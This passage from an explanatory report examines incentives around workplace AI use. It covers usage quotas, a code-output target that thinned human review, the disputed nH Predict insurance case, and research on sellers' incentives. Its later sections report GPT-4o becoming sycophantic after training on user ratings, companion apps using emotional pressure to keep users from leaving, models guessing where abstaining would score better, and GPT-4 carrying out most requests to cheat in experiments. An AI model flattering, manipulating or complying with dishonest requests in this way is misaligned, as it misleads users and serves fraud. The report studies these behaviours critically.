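| Many people stop exactly at the quota | A few people's work happens to need about that much use | Change the quota for some teams and see whether the cluster moves with it |
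| Use surges before the deadline | Real work, such as monthly reports, falls due then | Compare with months before the quota, or with staff who have no quota |
| People repeat the same query | They want a better answer | See whether repeats become more common near the deadline |
| Someone uses many tokens and finishes little | The problem was hard | Ask what came out of a random sample of the most expensive sessions |

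The last sign matters most for rankings. People competing for first place have no reason to stop at any particular number, so their results don't show the cluster that can form when people stop at a quota.

The size of a cluster gives a rough minimum for how many people the quota influenced. Suppose the quota is 200 queries a month, and 40 people send between 190 and 199, 150 send between 200 and 209, and 20 send between 210 and 219. Without a quota, the middle group would probably contain about 30 people, so the quota determined where roughly 120 people stopped. Some of their queries may still have been real. One person may have asked 195 real questions and added five jokes, while another copied the same sentence 200 times, and only the text of the queries can distinguish them.

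Staff who know that a manager reads their AI queries may take the sensitive ones to a private account. An employer can reduce this risk by having someone outside the line of management read a small random sample with the names removed. This is enough to estimate how much of the recorded use is real, but not to discipline anyone.

### Doubling the number of code changes

An output target is based on finished work instead of AI use, so pointless queries don't help anyone meet it. But it can put people who check the AI's work at a disadvantage, because checking leaves them less time to finish their own.

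*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set such a target in June 2025. He wanted engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the program. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

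By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Very little of the increase came right after the announcement. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to rise as they used it more. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute to AI an increase of about 46% per developer at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare each developer only with colleagues who hadn't yet started using AI, give average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, the true size of the effect is uncertain.

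He and colleagues found good evidence that people weren't splitting one change into several small ones, which would be the obvious way to game the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours could account for at most a fifth of the gain. But a longer change isn't necessarily more valuable when AI can write an extra hundred lines in seconds, and He and colleagues say they didn't measure what the added code was worth.

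The reviewers had a harder time. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% to 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce:

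| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that no colleague had reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Approving without comment doesn't prove that she skipped the reading, since good code may need no comment. But a reviewer with twice as many changes to read and no more time for careful reviews would produce this pattern.

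The target gave her little reason to do otherwise. It counted each engineer's merged changes, so an hour spent reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to her total. But this incentive may not have caused the decline in review. The study covers one company with one target, and AI would probably have produced more code than the reviewers could handle even without a target.

Evidence from other software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that contributors closed most joint human-AI pull requests without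 explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied attracted more comments than those from humans. Volunteers on open-source projects rarely have a monthly output target, so targets can't be the only reason people let AI code through unreviewed.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

If weaker review had let many bad changes through, developers should have had to undo more of them with reverts, which are new pull requests that cancel earlier ones. He and colleagues found that reverts declined slightly as a share of pull requests. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed fairly steady, drifting from 91% to 85%, but that is weak evidence of quality when the review that decides what gets merged has become more lenient.

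The revert rate is more informative, because it depends on what happens after the merge. It makes a sudden flood of obvious failures unlikely. But a developer reverts a change only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is better than patching it. Hypothetical figures show how the rate can stay flat while quality gets worse:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
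| Changes merged | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Merged changes with a serious defect | 40 (4%) | 180 (6%) |
| Share of those that someone notices and reverts | 50% | 33% |
| Reverts | 20 (2%) | 60 (2%) |
| Serious defects left in the program | 20 | 120 |

The share of faults that someone notices could fall because fewer people have read the code, which is also why review became thinner. Developers with AI may also find it quicker to patch a fault than to revert the change. He and colleagues looked for such patches and found that, within two weeks of merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is reassuring about faults that developers quickly find themselves, but it doesn't cover faults that a customer reports three months later.

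The revert rate could also have stayed flat because the automated reviewers catch most of what people used to catch. To check, the company could have experienced engineers closely examine random samples of merged changes from before and after the target was introduced, without telling them the dates. It could also compare records of system failures and security holes from the two periods. If the engineers found no more defects per change in the later sample, the company would have good reason to think that much of the old human review had been unnecessary.

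### A health insurer's target for length of stay

Some targets measure agreement with the AI. The best-known alleged case is at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth. It manages care after patients leave hospital for people in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Its nH Predict software estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need nursing facility care.

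In November 2023, the news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressured its medical staff to cut off payments in line with the algorithm, according to KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege*. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the reporters' own account of their investigation, adds that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days and that employees who didn't comply could lose their jobs. The target was for 2023 and appeared in naviHealth's internal documents, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article by an industry critic.

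If the allegation is true, the target left staff little room to depart from the predictions. Suppose it applied to a coordinator with 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days. The predicted total is 340 days, and 1% of that is 3.4 days. If one patient needs ten extra days, the coordinator misses the target unless her other patients leave a combined total of at least 6.6 days early. She could know that the prediction was wrong for that patient and still have a strong reason to follow it.

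UnitedHealth Group disputes this account. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that care coordinators can approve care, but only physicians called medical directors can deny it, and that these physicians assess each patient individually without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to plan for a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the stay should continue.

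Under that account, the algorithm could still influence the outcome. At each review, the coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, so pressure on her could lead to more referrals, and therefore more denials, even if the software never denied anything. In one documented case, a naviHealth medical director cited the estimated stay of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer qualified for coverage, according to records obtained by the STAT reporters Ross and Herman. The patient's insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth, so the case doesn't show what happened to UnitedHealth's own members.

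Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in 2023. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of their claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The order found these documents relevant to the case but did not decide whether the allegations are true. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the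 plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. By early October, the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so these figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

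The court's order takes the second figure from a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company hired naviHealth and began using the software at the same time, the increase could have come from the new reviewers, their instructions or the algorithm.

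The personnel records could provide a better test. If the target changed decisions, stays should have ended on or near the predicted day more often after it took effect. A good algorithm would produce some clustering around that day even without a target, so the change over time matters more than the amount of clustering. The records might also show whether coordinators whose patients stayed longer than predicted got worse evaluations, even when their patients were unusually ill.

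### Use that workers hide

Workers may also have reasons to use AI less openly than their employer would like. The Irish Times reported that after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many office workers worried that colleagues would think they were cheating, and were more likely to hide their AI use than boast about it. This is a journalist's summary without supporting figures, and attitudes have changed as employers have begun to demand AI use.

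The *Barriers to AI Adoption* experiment, described earlier, gives firmer evidence of the motive, because its participants avoided the AI's advice when an evaluator was watching. This suggests that some people will use AI if they can hide it, but the experiment didn't test that.

A quota for AI use doesn't necessarily reveal hidden use. Suppose an analyst has to send 200 queries a month to the company's assistant but fears that her manager will think she is replaceable if he learns how much AI contributes to her reports. She might send the assistant 200 trivial questions and draft the reports with a private AI account. The company's usage log would then show that she met the quota but omit the AI use that contributed to her reports.

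Hidden AI use also makes other people's checks less effective. A manager who thinks an experienced analyst wrote a report may focus on her reasoning and assume the sources exist. If he knew an AI had drafted it, he would look up the sources first.

Employers can't easily measure hidden use of AI. *Comprehension Audits* found traceable use of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period, but this is a minimum, because developers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a trace. Surveys may also undercount use, because people who hide it from their manager may hide it in a survey too, particularly if their employer runs it.

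Survey researchers use list experiments for such questions. They give half the staff, chosen at random, a list of four harmless statements, such as "I have worked through lunch this month", and ask only how many are true. The other half get the same list plus "I have used AI for work without telling my manager". If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second group's is 2.4, about 30% of staff have hidden their use, although nobody has individually admitted it. The estimate is imprecise unless several hundred people take part, and it still depends on their honesty.

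An employer could test whether people hide their AI use because they fear being judged by promising a random half of its teams that managers won't see individual usage figures. If those teams then use the company's assistant more than the other teams, and for more of their real work, being visible to managers was probably discouraging them.

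## Judging what AI sellers gain from users' trust

Employers who demand more AI use also increase AI sellers' revenue, at least when the sellers charge by the token. Sellers' own reasons to care how much people trust their products depend on how they make money. An assessor can ask whether a seller earns more or less from a user who checks the AI's answers more, or who is told "I don't know" more often.

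| How the seller earns | If a user checks more | If the AI answers "I don't know" more often |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | She may cancel if she finds many errors, or renew if she finds few | She may cancel because she wanted an answer, or renew because she can rely on the answers she does get |
| Charge for each use | Revenue rises if she pays the AI to check its own work, and falls if checking makes her give it fewer tasks | A short answer earns little, though a second attempt earns more |
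| Advertising | She sees fewer adverts if she leaves to look something up | The conversation may end sooner |

These entries are inferences, not measurements. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) note that many companion apps, which offer chat with an artificial friend or partner, make money from adverts, subscriptions and in-app purchases. They argue that all three reward longer use.

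A company selling a flat subscription gains from longer use only if it makes people more likely to renew. Suppose a subscriber pays £20 a month, costs £5 a month to serve and has a 5% chance of leaving each month. She stays for 20 months on average, which yields a profit of £300. If she starts chatting for longer, she may cost £7 a month. The seller's profit rises to £325 if her chance of leaving falls to 4%, but drops below £300 if it falls only to 4.5%.

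### Customers who leave over wrong answers

Sellers also lose customers when their AI is wrong, but only if the customers find out. Suppose an AI has 10,000 subscribers, and its guesses give 1,000 of them a seriously wrong answer each month. Half of those who notice cancel. If the AI answered "I don't know" instead of guessing, 100 subscribers would cancel out of frustration. Guessing therefore loses more customers only if more than 20% of the people who get wrong answers notice. This gives sellers the least commercial reason to prevent errors in the answers that users check least.

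Large buyers can correct some of this. A company that buys 5,000 licences at £20 a month spends £1.2 million a year, so it can afford to test the AI on several hundred questions with known answers. But it will probably test for the mistakes that cost it money. An insurer, for example, has more reason to look for claims that were wrongly paid than for claims that were wrongly refused.

### Training on users' approval

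After a language model's initial training, developers usually score its answers using several signals and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered people too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

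A hypothetical example shows how user approval, a useful training signal, can lead to flattery. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8, and training will favour flattery even though nobody asked for it. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift.

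User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to launch the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

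This is good evidence that rewarding approval can produce flattery, although OpenAI changed several things at once and can't say how much each contributed. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted flattery for profit. Its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and it reversed the update within days. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* by the programmer Willison, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Both statements are a seller's own account of an embarrassing failure, and neither explains how much user growth or revenue mattered to the people who approved the launch.

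OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems like this even when user tests look good. If it keeps that promise, users' approval alone will no longer be enough to justify a launch.

### Which answers people rated and trusted more

If people prefer flattery, training on their ratings will tend to produce it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this preference in two experiments with 1,604 people. The version that *Science* published in March 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

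In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom users of the forum site Reddit had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. One of these two experiments also varied whether participants were told that a human or an AI had written the reply. In the last experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on roughly seven-point scales.

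| | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, labelled human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its source's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its source's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
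| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Both chatbots in the live experiment ran on GPT-4o and differed only in their instructions, yet people thought the flattering one was more capable. This is direct evidence that a design can raise trust without making the AI more reliable. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it, but the flattery affected their judgement of the dispute just as much as it did without the label.

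The experiments are less informative about what a seller would lose by being honest. In the live chat, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would prefer the first to the second but not to a fair-minded adviser. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured whether people intended to return, but not whether they actually returned or would pay to do so.

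The researchers tested 11 models for flattery between March and August 2025. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time. The models did so more often, by an average of 48%, apparently in percentage points. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

The second result is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues made the models choose between "in the wrong" and "not in the wrong", and used only posts whose verdict was "in the wrong", so random answers would have sided with the poster half the time. The general advice questions are better evidence of a bias towards approval. Sellers have released many newer models since then, so neither rate should be taken as a measure of flattery in current ones.

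### Test scores that reward a guess

Sellers also advertise their models' scores on standard tests, and most of those tests give an AI no credit for admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI to a student taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. A developer who wants the highest score therefore has an incentive to train its model to always guess when it doesn't know.

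They propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p, the AI's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, each mistake loses three points. An AI that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, but one that is 70% likely to be right loses an average of 0.2 and should abstain.

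Like scoring, initial training leads models to invent answers. It teaches them to produce plausible text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that they will then make mistakes on facts with no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should invent an answer for at least about 20% of birthday questions. Later training can reduce such errors, but test scores give developers a reason not to reduce them as far as they could.

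In 2025, nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of their work, still finds that most popular tests favour guessing. One exception is in Anthropic's 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and deducts one for each wrong answer. Under this scoring, as under the payments in the film experiments, a guess is worth making only when confidence is above 50%.

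Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring could discourage a seller from making its AI more honest. They asked four models 4,326 factual questions and compared each model's average score with and without a method that had it answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed.

| | One point for a right answer, no penalty | One point for a right answer, one point off for a wrong one, with the rule stated |
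|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A company that advertised only accuracy would have rejected the method, but one that also counted mistakes would have adopted it. The method also gave higher scores when the researchers deducted points without telling the models, so the penalty itself reversed the incentive. Models that were told the rule could adjust how often they answered, but they didn't adjust enough. When the penalty was three or nine points per mistake, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

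The experiment shows that an accuracy score can penalise a more honest AI. It doesn't show how often developers have rejected such a method for that reason, or how much buyers care about the scores. Three of the four researchers did the work at OpenAI, and their explanation places much of the responsibility on the tests. But sellers choose which scores to advertise, and they can publish their error rates without waiting for the tests to change.

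### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

An app that makes money from people's attention has a reason to keep them talking. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, exchange a few messages with each of six companion apps, and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, did this.

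They then tested such replies on 1,161 adults who had chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes. Participants then had to send a goodbye but could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
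|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to tell the user | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every kind of pressure kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did, but not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

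The risk of losing customers may deter sellers from the crudest tactics. People said they were much more likely to abandon an app that begged or threatened them. But promising "one more thing" kept people on the app longest and didn't measurably increase their intention to leave, so a seller that tracked only usage time and cancellations would have good reason to keep doing it.

The gain per person is small. If an app earned 50p for each hour of attention, 82 extra seconds would be worth about a penny, and a million goodbyes a day would earn it about £11,000 a day. The experiment may overstate the extra time, because participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to rather than when they had somewhere else to be. It also can't show whether the trick would still work on someone who had already seen it many times.

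### Telling a profitable design from a deliberate one

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some companion platforms actively exploit the moment when users say goodbye. Their audit shows how the apps replied and their experiment shows that such replies work, but neither shows that a company chose them. On Character.ai, for example, users create many of the characters, and a clingy character could come from its creator or from the fiction in the model's training text. Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies, but it is only one app and differs from the others in many ways, so the comparison can't establish that the desire for profit explains the difference.

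Evidence of a company's motive would have to come from inside it. An investigator could look for instructions for the chatbot to delay users who try to leave, or for evidence that managers kept whichever version people used longest in tests. The investigator could also check whether managers learned of the harm and kept the design anyway, and whether their bonuses depended on how long people used the chatbot. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites an inquiry into companion chatbots that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened in September 2025, and an official inquiry can demand documents that outside researchers can't get.

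Motive is easier to judge when a seller makes a false claim in its own advertising. In 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado settled, and that August the FTC finalised an order that forbids the company to make such claims without reliable evidence.

An exaggeration of that size can mislead even a careful user. Suppose a teacher runs 100 essays through a detector, and ten of them are AI-written. If the detector is 98% accurate on both kinds of essay, about 84% of the essays it flags are AI-written, but if it is 53% accurate, only about 11% are. If the teacher believes the advert, she will overtrust the detector and accuse many innocent pupils, who will suffer most of the harm.

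### Making the software's maker pay

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make software companies bear more of the cost when their products hurt people. Makers will be liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. The legal blog Inside Privacy notes that the directive explicitly covers AI and other software, as well as psychological harm. The directive also makes claims easier to prove and widens companies' duty to disclose evidence, according to the law firm Reed Smith's update *EU Product Liability Directive*.

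Suppose a flaw in a health app will injure one user in 100,000, and each injury causes £50,000 of harm. The expected harm is 50p per user, and removing the flaw would cost 20p per user. If the company would lose only 5p per user in cancelled subscriptions, it saves money by leaving the flaw in place. If half of the injured users could also win full compensation, its expected loss would rise to 30p per user, and fixing the flaw would be cheaper. If only a quarter could win, the expected loss would be 17.5p, and leaving the flaw would be cheaper again. The company's incentive to fix the flaw therefore depends on what injured users must prove to win, as well as on the principle that the maker should pay.

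Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so companies won't have to pay for every wrong answer. Courts will have to decide what people can expect of a chatbot. They will consider how the maker presents the product, so a company that exaggerates its AI's reliability may increase its own liability. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses. Someone harmed by an app's dangerous medical advice could win a claim, but someone whose insurer wrongly refused to pay because of an AI's recommendation would need to rely on other laws.

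EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith, it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December, so older products stay under the old rules. By June, only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* also reported that many countries weren't making progress. People generally can't sue a private company under a directive until their country puts it into law, so the protection may arrive later in some countries than in others.

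De Chiara and colleagues' model suggests that users may check the AI less if the seller is liable. This is unlikely to matter much when users risk their own health, because few people would accept an injury for compensation. It matters more when a professional uses the AI and someone else gets hurt.

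## Testing whether people cheat through AI or take advantage of it

Making sellers liable for faulty AI won't stop users from having AI cheat for them or from taking advantage of an AI that cooperates with everyone. Surveys measure dishonesty poorly, so researchers give people a chance to cheat in a small way and vary the machine's role.

### Measuring lies with a die

The usual test is the die-roll task. A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and a higher report earns more money. Researchers can estimate how many people in a group lied, but not whether a particular person did. If 600 people roll a fair die, about 100 should get a six. If 200 report a six, about 100 of the 500 who rolled another number must have lied.

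Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a version in which the die appeared on a screen, so they could compare each report with the real roll. People tend to be more honest when their reports can be checked. Participants reported ten rolls and earned one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents. Everyone saw the same ten numbers, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. Someone who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents, so lying could add at most 25 cents.

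Köbis and colleagues cite earlier research in which behaviour in this task predicted fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. That is a good reason to think the task measures real dishonesty, but nobody can convert a rate of lying about dice into a rate of fraud at work.

### Four ways to report the same rolls

The project included 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the first main study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them. The researchers assigned them at random to one of four conditions:

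| Who reported the rolls | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| A program following the participant's rules | The rule for each of the six numbers was to report it truthfully | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | The participant chose the accurate set of examples out of three | about 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | The participant turned a seven-notch dial all the way to "maximize accuracy" | about 15% |

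Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to tell the program to lie, for example by entering "if the die shows 1, report 6". With the dial, she can ask for profit and leave the method to the program, which gives her plausible deniability.

The percentages exaggerate the effect of the dial, though, because six of its seven settings counted as dishonest. People who set it at random would have looked dishonest 86% of the time, which is about what the study found. But participants didn't choose at random, since between a third and a half of the dishonest ones chose maximum profit, and only one in six would have done so by chance. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls.

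The researchers hadn't expected honesty to fall when people wrote explicit rules, since those gave them little deniability. One possible reason, unrelated to machines, is that participants who reported for themselves had to lie again for each roll, while those who wrote rules decided once for all ten. Researchers could test this by having another group report all ten rolls themselves on a single form.

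The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a program could choose whether to use it. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vaguer, but about half did so with every interface. If people had been looking for an excuse to cheat, more of them should have delegated when offered the dial. The interface seems to have changed what people asked the program to do, but not how many people delegated.

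People who chose to delegate were about as honest as people who had no choice. If the participants who kept the task were as honest as the group without a program, about 45% of everyone offered the dial cheated, compared with 85% of those who used it. An employer considering such an interface would need both figures, the first for the whole workforce and the second for employees who use the tool.

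### Whether the dial invites cheating

Participants may also see a dial marked "maximize profit" as permission. If they believe the experimenter is offering a legitimate choice, they have no wrongdoing to deny. Köbis and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered by changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and got similar results. But both versions invited people to put profit first, and neither mentioned honesty.

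A follow-up experiment by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025), tested the wording more directly. All 788 participants used the dial. Half could preview the ten reports that the program would make at each setting. Separately, half had a dial that ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating" instead of from accuracy to profit. Each participant therefore appears twice in this table:

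| | Average setting (1 = honest, 7 = maximum) | Chose 1 | Chose 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a preview | 4.09 | 22% | 24% |
| With a preview | 4.28 | 20% | 27% |
| Labels: accuracy and profit | 4.80 | 11% | 31% |
| Labels: honesty and cheating | 3.56 | 30% | 20% |

The preview made no significant difference, although people who had it looked at an average of 7.5 settings before deciding, compared with 2.8 without it. This counts against the idea that people cheated because they could tell themselves they didn't know what the program would do. The labels did make a difference, which suggests that what mattered was whether people had to call it cheating.

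The new labels may also have worked by signalling that the researchers disapproved, and 70% of the people who saw them still asked for some overreporting. A company is unlikely to sell software with a setting called "maximize cheating". It could replace "maximise my refund" with "claim only what I can prove", but this milder wording might not have the same effect.

### Writing instructions to people and to machines

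Many people now give AI systems written instructions instead of turning a dial. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people report die rolls themselves and also write instructions for a human agent and a chatbot to report them. About 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, according to what the writers said they wanted. Independent readers put the figure at 40%.

The writers asked humans to cheat about as often as they asked the chatbot to, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. So the experiment gives no evidence that people would rather cheat through AI than through another person.

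People who wrote their own instructions could be as vague as they liked, yet they asked for cheating much less often than people who used the dial. The chance to be vague therefore doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make people ask for cheating. The dial also gave people a ready-made request, so they didn't have to word it themselves.

People did slightly prefer cheating through AI in a second task, which was closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Of 1,390 instructions to agents, about 10% were to declare no income and 12% were to declare only part of it.

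On average, participants reported wanting the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent 85.0%. On earnings of £100, that difference would reduce the tax by about 74p. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on self-reported intentions, and neither human readers nor language models could detect it in the instructions. The researchers had also excluded 257 of 993 recruits for writing instructions that made no sense, often because they had misunderstood the task.

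Köbis and colleagues point out that small differences can add up to a lot of money across a tax system. After trying all the options, 74% of participants in each task said they would rather do a similar one themselves. People may therefore cheat less through AI if software still lets them do the task themselves.

### Who carries out a dishonest request

The larger difference was in how the agents responded to the instructions. The researchers recruited other people to act as the human agents and paid them a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023.

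| Response to a request for full cheating | Die rolls: people | Die rolls: GPT-4 | Tax: people | Tax: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated fully | 42% | 93% | 26% | 61% |

In the tax task, people and GPT-4 each declared all the income in 35% of cases. People declared part of it in 39% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 4%. Comparing only how often each fully complied with the requests to cheat hides the fact that GPT-4 refused them as often as people did.

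The difference could still matter a lot. In the die-roll study, about 15 in every 100 written instructions asked for full cheating. At these rates, human agents would carry out about six of those requests and GPT-4 about 14. If easier delegation through AI led people to send 300 instructions instead of 100, GPT-4 would carry out about 42 requests for full cheating, even though the share of instructions asking for it had stayed the same.

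Human agents at work may refuse less often than these participants did. Refusing cost an agent in the experiment at most 50 cents, and she would never meet the person who wrote the instruction. An assistant whose manager tells her to inflate an invoice may fear losing her job if she refuses. But she might also expect trouble if she complied and somebody found out, which an anonymous participant had little reason to fear.

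People may also pick an AI because they know it will cheat. In a supplementary study, participants chose between agents after seeing how each had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A seller whose model refuses requests to cheat could therefore lose customers to a seller whose model complies.

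### Six warnings to the AI

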